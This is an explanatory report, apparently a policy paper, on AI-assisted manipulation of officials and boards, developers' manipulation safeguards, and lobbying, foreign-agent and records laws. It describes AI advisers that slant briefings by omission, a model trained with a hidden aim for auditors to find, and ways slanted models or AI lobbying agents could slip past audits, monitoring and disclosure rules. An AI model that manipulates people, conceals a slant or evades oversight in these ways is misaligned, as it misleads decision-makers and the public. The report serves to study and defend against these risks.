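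Before reading the briefing, members can write down what they would need to know, then check whether the briefing leaves any of it out. An independent reviewer can also help catch omissions. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote a 12-question checklist that leaders can use to review both the content of a team's recommendation and how the team reached it.

### Dissenters and devil's advocates

Even when a group has all the facts it needs, its members may never combine them. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good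 and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore initially preferred a weaker candidate.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, mainly because the groups talked longer and mentioned more of the facts. The last row suggests that access to the evidence matters even more. A director who objects after reading only the AI's briefing may make the others think harder, but she can't tell them what the briefing left out.

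Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever that person believes. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found this improves group decisions, but genuine dissent seems to work better. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants read identical arguments from a dissenter who either believed them or had been asked to make them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that people produced more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere. Their earlier work suggested that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for their original view.

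*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that, among 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) found that groups that combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action.

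The chair can use the private judgements from the start of the process to identify who really disagrees. She can then give that person time, the original documents and access to the staff who know the facts, instead of asking someone who agrees with her to argue the opposing case.

### Records and delay

A useful record includes the model's name and version, the reasons for the decision, and every prompt and answer, including those left out of the final paper. A reviewer can then see that an aide asked the same question six times, or that twenty briefings left out the same kind of fact. Public bodies may also have a legal duty to keep such records. The records need protection from spies.

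Delay helps most when people use it to check the information they have. The American officials who nearly boarded the Chinese ship discovered that the report was false because they looked at it again before the operation began. Waiting for the effect of a persuasive conversation to wear off would take too long, because it can last more than a month.

### Ordinary error and deliberate manipulation

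Most of the evidence for these steps comes from studies of ordinary error. Buçinca's simulated AI misread photographs, the structured interviews corrected interviewers' own mistakes, and the tests of neutral wording measured an unintended bias. The listed sources and the experiments on dissent also dealt with people who were mistaken, not with an adviser working against them. None of these studies tested classifying decisions, keeping records of prompts or waiting several days.

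The hidden-profile experiment comes closest to manipulation by omission, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead each student. But the students in the room had all the facts between them. If an AI adviser omits the rival's interest in buying a plant, perhaps nobody at the meeting will know about it.

In experiments by Fisher and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues, the one step people took before talking to a deliberately slanted AI was to record a first judgement. Many still moved towards the AI's hidden aim, so recording a judgement did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but neither experiment included a comparison group that skipped this step.

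A manipulator can also adapt to a board's checks, whereas accidental errors don't change in response to them. A manipulator who knows that the board checks its sources might plant the same figure on several websites. The board can respond by varying who does the checking and by consulting documents that outsiders can't edit, such as its own contracts.

### A board decision in 48 hours

Suppose the manufacturer that is considering closing its plant receives an offer at 9 a.m. on Monday. A rival will pay £15 million and keep all 600 workers if the five-member board accepts by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The chief executive still leans towards closure.

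| Time | What the board does |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 to 11 a.m. | Classifies the sale as large and irreversible, confirms the offer on a known number and asks for more time |
| Monday, 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Each director reads the accounts and privately estimates what keeping the plant is worth |
| Monday, 3 p.m. to Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Different people assess the plant's finances, its customers, the rival's ability to pay and the legal risks |
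| Tuesday, 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Finance staff check the decisive facts |
| Tuesday, 4 to 8 p.m. | The board reviews each rating, hears the dissenter and then discusses the whole decision |
| Wednesday, 7 to 9 a.m. | The board votes after a night's sleep and records its reasons |

The rival confirms the offer but refuses an extension. The directors estimate the value of keeping the plant at £0, £5 million, £10 million, £20 million and £25 million. The average is £12 million, so selling looks slightly better. The director who wrote £25 million genuinely opposes the sale, and the chair asks her to prepare the case against it.

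An analyst who doesn't know what the chief executive wants then questions the AI adviser. The adviser estimates that keeping the plant would cost the company £20 million over ten years, because demand for the plant's products will fall by a fifth. When the analyst asks for the best case for keeping the plant, the adviser points out that the annual loss has shrunk from £12 million to £3 million.

Both claims have problems. The demand forecast comes from a trade website, which took it from a report the rival paid for. The forecast could still be right, but the board has no independent support for it. This year's loss would have been £5 million without a one-off insurance payment. With the forecast removed and the loss corrected, the adviser estimates that keeping the plant is worth £6 million.

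If the directors had read the first answer before making their own estimates and moved 55% of the way towards it, their average would have dropped to about −£6 million. Selling would then have looked better by more than £20 million. Counting the adviser's corrected figure as one estimate in six gives £11 million, so selling looks better by only £4 million. The directors' average could easily be wrong by that much, since the spread of their estimates suggests a typical error of about £4.6 million, and more if reading the same accounts led them to make the same mistakes.

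On Tuesday afternoon the dissenter reports that, according to the plant's manager, the plant's largest customer will decide next month whether to renew a five-year contract. The AI adviser had not mentioned this because the negotiations were not in any file it could search.

The board votes 4 to 1 to let the offer lapse and invites the rival to keep talking. It can still try to sell the plant after hearing from the customer, but if it sold now, it could not expect to buy the plant back. The rival may offer less next month or lose interest, and the minutes record that the directors knew this when they voted.

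## What AI developers do to prevent manipulation

AI developers can see how a model was trained and what its customers are doing with it, while a leadership team can check a briefing the model helped produce but can't see either of those things. Several developers have published rules on manipulation. Some rules set a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and others cover how customers may use a model and how the model should behave.

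### Capability thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls the threshold exploratory. Before releasing a model that reaches it, the company would need a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

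The April 2026 revision added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These thresholds cover weapons such as biological and chemical agents, and models that might escape human control. Manipulation has no lower threshold, although Google DeepMind may add more later.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A model would have reached the highest risk level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category that April because the company judged that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wrote that society does have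 to deal with much of the problem, but that this is a poor reason to stop tracking it.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for it as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In its announcement, OpenAI said the document explains how its practices fit European and Californian rules, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore seems to have added manipulation mainly because regulators expect developers to address it.

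The European AI Office's code of practice of July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Companies that sign the code agree to assess these risks in their most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the legal duties behind the code.

### Rules for customers and models

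When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it said it would rely on other measures. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists investigations of misuse, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models were not supposed to produce content aimed at manipulating the political views of specific individuals or groups.

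In 2025, Anthropic relaxed its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign material. Its usage policy now allows ordinary political writing but still forbids deception and voter targeting. A lobbyist who used AI to draft an honest letter to a minister would probably comply with Anthropic's rules but might break OpenAI's.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. One warning sign of manipulation is influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing to the person. A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but may not direct it to manipulate the product's users against their interests. These are training aims and don't guarantee how Claude will behave.

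### One attempt on one person

Manipulating one decision-maker would not cross any of the thresholds, because they apply to what a model can do across many conversations. A model that swayed one official in fifty would not seem to change beliefs "systematically".

The definition of serious harm also excludes many official decisions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if one incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. California's law on advanced AI uses the same figures. The harm from tricking a minister into approving a newspaper merger would fall far below both limits, though an air strike ordered under the same kind of manipulation might exceed them.

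Google DeepMind's threshold could cover more cases, because it refers to expected harm. Suppose people use a model in 2,000 attempts to manipulate officials, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the public £100 million. The expected harm is £2 billion. But the company would arrive at such a figure only if it included officials in its scenarios.

Other parts of the framework could weaken its protection against targeted manipulation. Google DeepMind notes that small, private releases may pose much less risk than public ones. This makes sense for weapons information, but a chatbot installed only in a cabinet office is a small, private release to some of the most valuable targets in the country. The company may also accept a risk more readily if competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds little risk, but if every company reasoned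 this way, none would have to improve.

The European code comes closest to covering the manipulation of a single official, because its definition of harmful manipulation includes the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers. But the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale, so a company would have to assess whether its model makes such manipulation easier in general, without having to prevent each attempt.

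Usage rules apply even to a single attempt at manipulation, but they work only if the developer notices the attempt or the model recognises the request and refuses it.

### Trials with people

Google DeepMind's 2026 study is the most detailed test of AI manipulation that a developer has published. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which argued for one side. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead. Everyone then gave a final opinion and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

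| Subject | What participants judged | Effect of the AI compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy | Changed more opinions and led more people to sign a petition, with no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Changed more opinions and led more people to stake their bonus |
| Health | Which of two invented supplements was better | Mixed effects on opinions and no clear effect on actions |

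The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. When researchers gave it a goal but no manipulative tactics, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views on health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and the model's built-in caution about medical subjects may have made its responses duller.

Giving the model a list of manipulative tactics usually made no clear difference to its success. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups. These were correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so they don't show which tactics work.

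Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If findings don't carry over from one country's survey workers to another's, or from investments to supplements, there is little reason to assume they apply to ministers. The researchers also had to avoid real harm, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities. They did not test the model as a tool for someone else's campaign, which is how a lobbyist or spy would probably use it.

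Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller study, of 610 people in Britain, that informed the decision to release the model. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The manipulation results don't include the score that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to it.

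A finding of "not significantly more" is also weak reassurance in a study of this size. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the number in the report's persuasion group, the trial would have missed a true difference of five percentage points about 70% of the time. Several such increases could add up to a large one without any new model testing significantly worse than the last.

### Simulated targets

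Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model try to persuade another. The 2025 edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sorted 18 models into risk zones. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached the red zone, where a developer should suspend work.

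In the February 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues tested ten newer models. Each model changed a simulated voter's attitude in 82.2% to 98.8% of trials. In a second test, the models tried to change how the voter would vote. Their success rates ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%, and only five exceeded 80%.

The attitude test counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. A minister who moved from firmly opposed to slightly less opposed would count as a success, although her decision would be the same. The models also ranked differently on the two tests. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at changing votes.

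The scores also depend heavily on the target. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to developers training chatbots to please people, which makes them easy to persuade. When they retrained two small models to resist persuasion and tested them against the same eight persuaders, the average shift fell by about 60% in one model and 49% in the other. Tests on a chatbot playing a voter are therefore weak evidence of how a minister would respond, since a minister has a record to defend and advisers to consult, and will still be in office afterwards.

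Simulated targets are more useful for testing what a model will attempt, as the research group FAR.AI does with its Attempt to Persuade Eval. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that four leading models in August 2025 tried to persuade almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful topics. The group later found that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. But a model that did well on this test would probably still agree to help persuade a minister to approve a merger, because the request would not look harmful.

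Even here the simulation can mislead. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people.

### Tests of political even-handedness

A model could also favour one side without anyone asking it to. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of matching requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge was a Claude model, which might share Claude's slant, but Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it.

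A good score means the model treats the political left and right alike on the subjects tested. The model could still favor one company over another. A model could also score well by giving both sides equal help in manipulating people.

A ministry could adapt the method to its own decisions. For example, its staff could describe a proposed merger to a model, ask for an assessment, then swap the companies' names and ask again. If the assessment changes when only the names have changed, the model is biased. This test can't detect facts that the model leaves out about both companies.

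### Who can check the safeguards

Developers run most of these tests themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the 2026 revision of the framework an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind did bring in outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro, who tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They found few overtly harmful answers, but a briefing can be slanted without being overtly harmful.

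| Safeguard | Who could verify it | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | The developer, or a customer that runs its own copy | A slant from training, or a different prompt in a private version |
| Audit for hidden slants | Auditors with access to the model and its training data | A slant on a subject that nobody tests |
| Account monitoring | The developer, or an authority that can demand its records | One ordinary-looking request, or a model running on the attacker's own computers |
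| Separate government version | The government that buys it | A fault that the public version doesn't have |

Readers of a published prompt, such as Grok's, can't confirm that it is the one in use. A ministry can solve this by writing its own prompt and recording every change. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and limits on access are enough for now to address misuse by a developer's own employees.

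Auditors check whether the model itself has a slant, and a 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that their success depends on how much access they have. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. With only four teams, the result is suggestive at best, but most governments have the same limited access as the fourth team.

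If a model is slanted on only one subject in 2,000, an auditor who asks about 500 random subjects has a 22% chance of including an affected one. Officials know which decisions are coming, so they can test the model on the relevant subjects first.

Monitoring works best against operations that use many accounts or repeat themselves. A single manipulative request to improve a letter to a minister looks much like thousands of honest ones, and only the developer can see it. Closer monitoring would also mean reading more of what officials, journalists and lobbyists write to the AI in confidence.

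Government versions of AI models can keep a ministry's questions out of public systems and let the ministry control when the model changes. They may also behave differently from the public product. For example, the Claude Gov models that Anthropic introduced for American security agencies in 2025 refuse fewer requests involving classified material. Test results for the public product may not apply to a government version, and outside researchers can't repeat the tests on it. The buyer therefore needs its own testers, and a contract that gives them the prompt, notice of every update and enough access to look for a hidden aim.

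## Lobbying disclosure, foreign-agent registration and records laws

A ministry can use its contract with an AI supplier to find out what instructions a chatbot has been given, but journalists, voters and rival lobbyists can't. They depend on disclosure laws, which make people who try to influence officials reveal whom they work for, and on records laws, which preserve what officials write and receive. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human lobbyists in mind. The laws apply to people who use AI, but they often don't cover software that contacts an official on its own or answers an official's question.

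### When a lobbyist must register in the United States

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid attempts to influence federal officials. It defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication, including an email, made for a client to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive-branch official about matters such as a bill, a regulation or a nomination.

A person counts as a client's lobbyist if she makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20% of her working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and preparation for the contacts count towards the 20%. Her employer then has 45 days to register. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has been exempt from registering for any client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter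 on lobbying.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cover public testimony, comments on the public record, written replies to an official's request for specific information, or campaigns that urge the public to write to officials. It would therefore have revealed little about the 20,000 comments that Californian air regulators received, even if those comments had gone to a federal agency.

### When someone is a foreign agent

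Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, when foreign propaganda was spreading in the United States. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter the propagandists. FARA allows people to work for a foreign government but requires them to disclose it, however little time or money is involved.

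The duty to register under FARA applies to anyone who acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, and carries out a covered activity within the United States. The principal can be a foreign government, party, company or individual. Covered activities include work such as political consulting, raising or spending money, and representing the principal before officials. *FARA's Future*, published by Mondaq, explains that they include attempts to influence the public as well as the government.

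The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) exempts diplomats, lawyers in open legal proceedings, non-political traders and people doing academic or religious work, among others. A lobbyist for a foreign company can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration* links this exemption to a sharp fall in FARA registrations in the mid-1990s.

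### Fewer prosecutions and unfinished rules

In a memo on 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", as Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* reports. The same limit applied to Section 951, a related law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. The Justice Department's FARA unit was to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance. The memo also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026).

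The memo reduced the risk of prosecution but did not change who must register. A later administration could withdraw it and, under the usual federal time limit, prosecute conduct from the previous five years.

Some prosecutions have continued. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, and his associate Esther Nuhfer of secretly lobbying American officials for the Venezuelan government and its state oil company. According to Mondaq, the work was connected with a $50 million contract, and the officials included Marco Rubio, who was then a senator and later testified at the trial.

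In another case, prosecutors accused Linda Sun, a senior aide in New York's state government, of keeping Taiwanese representatives away from her superiors and altering her superiors' messages on subjects that mattered to Beijing. Her trial ended in December 2025 with a hung jury.

The department is also revising its rules. Jenner & Block thought the draft published in January 2025 would probably narrow the exemptions for commercial work. But in August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule that would make exemptions more widely available to companies and law firms, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

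Mondaq's *Final Rules (Finally)?* notes that the department gave no date for a decision. The lawyers Bowman and Ginsburg (2026) still described the changes as likely on 23 November, in *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime*.

The rule would also clarify how agents must label digital media. This could matter for AI, because a chatbot may repeat the claims in a properly labelled article without the label.

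### Schemes in Britain, the EU, Canada and Australia

Other countries have narrower definitions of the foreign party but sometimes broader lists of activities:

| Scheme | Whose influence it covers | What requires registration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Foreign powers, including governments and ruling parties | Political influence at their direction, and almost any activity for the states on a stricter list | 28 days, or 10 for the stricter list |
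| EU Transparency Register | Any organisation or client, foreign or not | Trying to influence EU policy or legislation | Before certain meetings |
| Canada's Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act | Foreign states and bodies linked to them | Contacting officials, informing the public, or providing money or services in connection with a political process | 14 days |
| Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme | Foreign governments, political organisations and people or bodies linked to them | Lobbying, communications and payments intended to influence politics | 14 days |

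The British scheme took effect on 1 July 2025, with Russia and Iran on the stricter list. Under Home Office guidance, a direction must involve some element of control or expectation, so a friendly request does not count. A contract or payment can supply that element, but a grant with no instructions attached is not enough. Failing to register can lead to up to two years in prison, or up to five for activity involving a country on the stricter list.

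An ordinary foreign company is outside this scheme, so Axel Springer could lobby about the Telegraph without registering. Britain's domestic lobbying law of 2014 is narrower still, covering only consultants who communicate personally with ministers or the top civil servants in their departments. It would not have covered Frédéric Michel's texts about BSkyB, because he worked for News Corp itself and wrote mostly to a special adviser.

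The EU gets lobbyists to register mainly by making registration a condition of certain meetings with its institutions, such as those with commissioners. In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on paid lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. Member states would keep national registers, and the penalties would be fines rather than prison.

Canada's Parliament passed a foreign-agent registration law in June 2024 and let the government decide when it takes effect. The law covers work done at the direction of a foreign principal or "in association with" one, which would include looser partnerships. Australia's scheme dates from 2018, and in 2024 a parliamentary committee found serious flaws in it.

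### A lobbyist with AI-written material

A lobbyist who hands a congressional aide an AI-written briefing has the same duties as if he had written it himself, because he made the contact. He doesn't have to disclose that he used AI. If he is working for a foreign ministry, FARA requires him to register and to tell the aide that he is a registered agent. The British scheme would also apply if a foreign ministry directed him to give the briefing to a British minister.

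AI could still take him below the 20% threshold. Suppose he works 100 hours for a client in three months, including 10 hours of meetings with officials and 20 hours preparing for them. Lobbying takes 30% of his time. If AI cuts the preparation to 5 hours and his other work stays the same, lobbying takes 15 of 85 hours, or about 18%. He then no longer counts as a lobbyist for that client, even though he still spends 10 hours meeting officials.

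### An autonomous agent that emails staff

Suppose an autonomous agent (a program that plans and carries out its own steps towards a goal) emails 3,000 congressional aides for a client and answers their replies. The emails look like lobbying contacts because they are written communications on the client's behalf. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual, so the agent doesn't count as one.

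If the client pays a consultant only to run the agent, a court would probably treat the emails as the consultant's own, as it would if he had used ordinary bulk-mail software. Lobbying would then be nearly all his work for the client, so he would count as a lobbyist. His defence would be that he never wrote, read or approved the emails, and the Act does not resolve whether that defence would succeed.

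The gap is clearer if the client runs the agent itself. An employee who supervises it for 3 hours of a 40-hour week spends 7.5% of her time on lobbying. Even if every email the agent sends counts as hers, she is below the threshold. If the company has no other lobbyists, it doesn't have to register, however much it spends on the software.

FARA has no time threshold, so an American who ran the AI agent for a foreign government would probably have to register. But if the foreign ministry ran it from its own capital, nobody in the United States would be acting as the government's agent. FARA works best when a foreign government needs local help, and AI could reduce that need. Britain's political tier has the same weakness because it covers only arrangements between a foreign power and another party.

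### A foreign state that pays to shape a chatbot

When a foreign state pays to influence a chatbot that officials consult, whether anyone must register as a foreign agent depends mostly on whom the state pays. If it pays an American company to make the chatbot favour its position on sanctions, and both know that officials use the product, the company would be acting at a foreign government's request to influence policy, so the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) would probably require it to register.

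The British scheme is harder to apply to chatbots. It covers communications made to ministers at a foreign power's direction, but the statute doesn't specify whether a chatbot's answer is a communication by the company that runs it. Canada's wording fits chatbots better because it includes providing a service.

If a foreign state pays a marketing firm to publish pages for chatbots to find, the firm may have to register in the country where it works. The chatbot company has no duty to register, because it doesn't know about the arrangement. If the state publishes the pages itself from abroad, there is no intermediary to register. Criminal law may still apply. For example, Britain's offence of foreign interference covers some deception on behalf of a foreign power and carries up to 14 years in prison.

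### A developer's chatbot on regulating the developer

Suppose an aide asks a chatbot whether Congress should require outside audits of AI companies, and the company that made the chatbot opposes such audits. None of the American laws requires the company to disclose its interest in the answer. No individual has made a lobbying contact, and even if the answer counted as the company's communication, it might fall under the exception for written replies to an official's request. FARA applies only when there is a foreign principal.

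If the company's human lobbyist gave the aide the same answer, his time and the company's spending would count towards registration. A large developer is probably registered already because of its human lobbyists, but its lobbying reports don't have to include the answers its products give officials about AI policy. The aide can work out the conflict of interest from the product's name, unless her department uses the product under a different name.

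### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, regardless of who the client is. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

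The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived, such as the public that a minister serves. An authority would still have trouble proving that the minister would otherwise have decided differently, especially if she deliberated in private. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ban would not cover manipulation of some of the most dangerous decisions.

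Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that emails aides in the European Parliament would need such a notice. A minister who opens a chatbot already knows it is AI, and the notice wouldn't tell her who had slanted it. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, such a notice did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

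### Whether a president's chatbot prompts are records

After reports that President Trump had questioned Grok in the Oval Office, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to him on 28 October 2026. They argued that any prompts Trump and his staff had submitted to chatbots for official duties, and the answers, belong to the United States and that the White House must preserve them (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

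They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk, they also wanted to know whether AI companies could keep the prompts or train models on them, and whether the White House logged its staff's use of chatbots.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers documentary material in any form, including digital, that the president or his advisory staff create or receive in activities related to his official duties. A question to a chatbot about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president easily fits this definition. A question about Trump's legacy might be purely private, depending on what he asked. The Act also requires presidents to adequately document their deliberations and decisions, so deleting a chat would not remove that duty.

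But on 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it. A White House spokeswoman said Trump would still run a "rigorous records retention program", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*. Record-keeping would then be a policy that the White House could change.

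In May, Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act likely constitutional and ordered most White House offices to follow it. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* reports that the order does not bind Trump because courts generally can't restrain a president's official conduct. Once he sends staff a record he created, his aides' duties under the order apply to it. If he asked Grok a question on someone else's device and no aide received a copy, the order might not protect the exchange.

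The government appealed. At the 16 October hearing, the judges pressed its lawyer on how far a president's control over his papers extends (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

### The White House reply

A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times. This doesn't establish that presidential records are being kept, because the administration's lawyers say the Presidential Records Act imposes no valid requirement on the president.

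No public report shows that the briefing took place. Later in November the White House counsel, William Scharf, wrote to senior Democrats that officials did not have to honour their requests for documents, because the party would not control Congress until January. He said their letters were meant to "harass and aggrandize". *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats' Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* (Gooding, 2026) describes a reply to many such letters but doesn't mention the one about chatbots.

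Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Before the election, Cortellessa (2026) wrote in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if the party won the House.

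The White House may resist by claiming executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential. Scharf has said the privilege can cover talks with outside advisers about official decisions, according to Fakti.bg's *White House to challenge congressional subpoenas targeting Trump*. Musk might count as such an adviser, but it is less clear that Grok would, so the dispute could also depend on whether software can take a role that the law gives to people.

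### Records in agencies, Congress and Britain

The National Archives expects federal agencies to keep AI prompts and results that they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business, but each agency decides when casual use becomes official, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The analyst's questions about the Chinese ship should clearly count as official use. An aide who asks a chatbot for background before a meeting could more easily argue that the exchange was only for convenience.

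Congress has exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, and by custom a member's office papers belong to the member. The public therefore has no general right to see the chatbot conversations of congressional staff who now draft amendments with AI. British ministers have less protection, as the disclosure of Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT showed.

Even a complete set of prompts and answers may not show why an AI system's answers were slanted. The system prompt and training data usually stay with the company, so they may not count as material the president "created or received". A government can use its contracts to require the supplier to keep dated copies of the system prompt and make them available to investigators.

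### Reform and its costs

The 20% time threshold is the easiest part of American lobbying law to fix. Congress could require registration from anyone who pays for more than a set number of automated contacts with officials in a quarter, however little time people spend on them. This would cover a company that runs its own AI lobbying agent. A high enough number would exempt a small charity that uses AI to write to a few committees, and people writing to their own representatives on their own behalf should be exempt altogether.

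A duty to label all AI-assisted letters would be much harder to justify. It would burden constituents who need help with their English, and a dishonest campaign could ignore it. The label also wouldn't reveal who paid for the letter, which is usually more useful to the official reading it.

Some legislators want lobbyists for foreign clients to register under both the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which would end the exemption that reduced FARA registrations in the 1990s. The change would bring more people under FARA, which is already very broad. Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) warns that FARA, if read literally, could require charities, universities and think tanks to register for some routine activities. Australia's broad scheme led former prime minister Kevin Rudd to register interviews with foreign public broadcasters, including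 the BBC.

Broad laws also let officials choose whom to pursue. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum listed possible FARA violations among the subjects for investigations into political violence. The memorandum also singled out tax-exempt groups, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws*. A year later the Justice Department publicly reminded people of the penalties for failing to register. Izant and Turgeon (2026) saw a danger for protesters, as they wrote in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*. If Congress extended FARA to anyone who publishes material a chatbot might repeat, it would give the government power over almost every website with a foreign donor.

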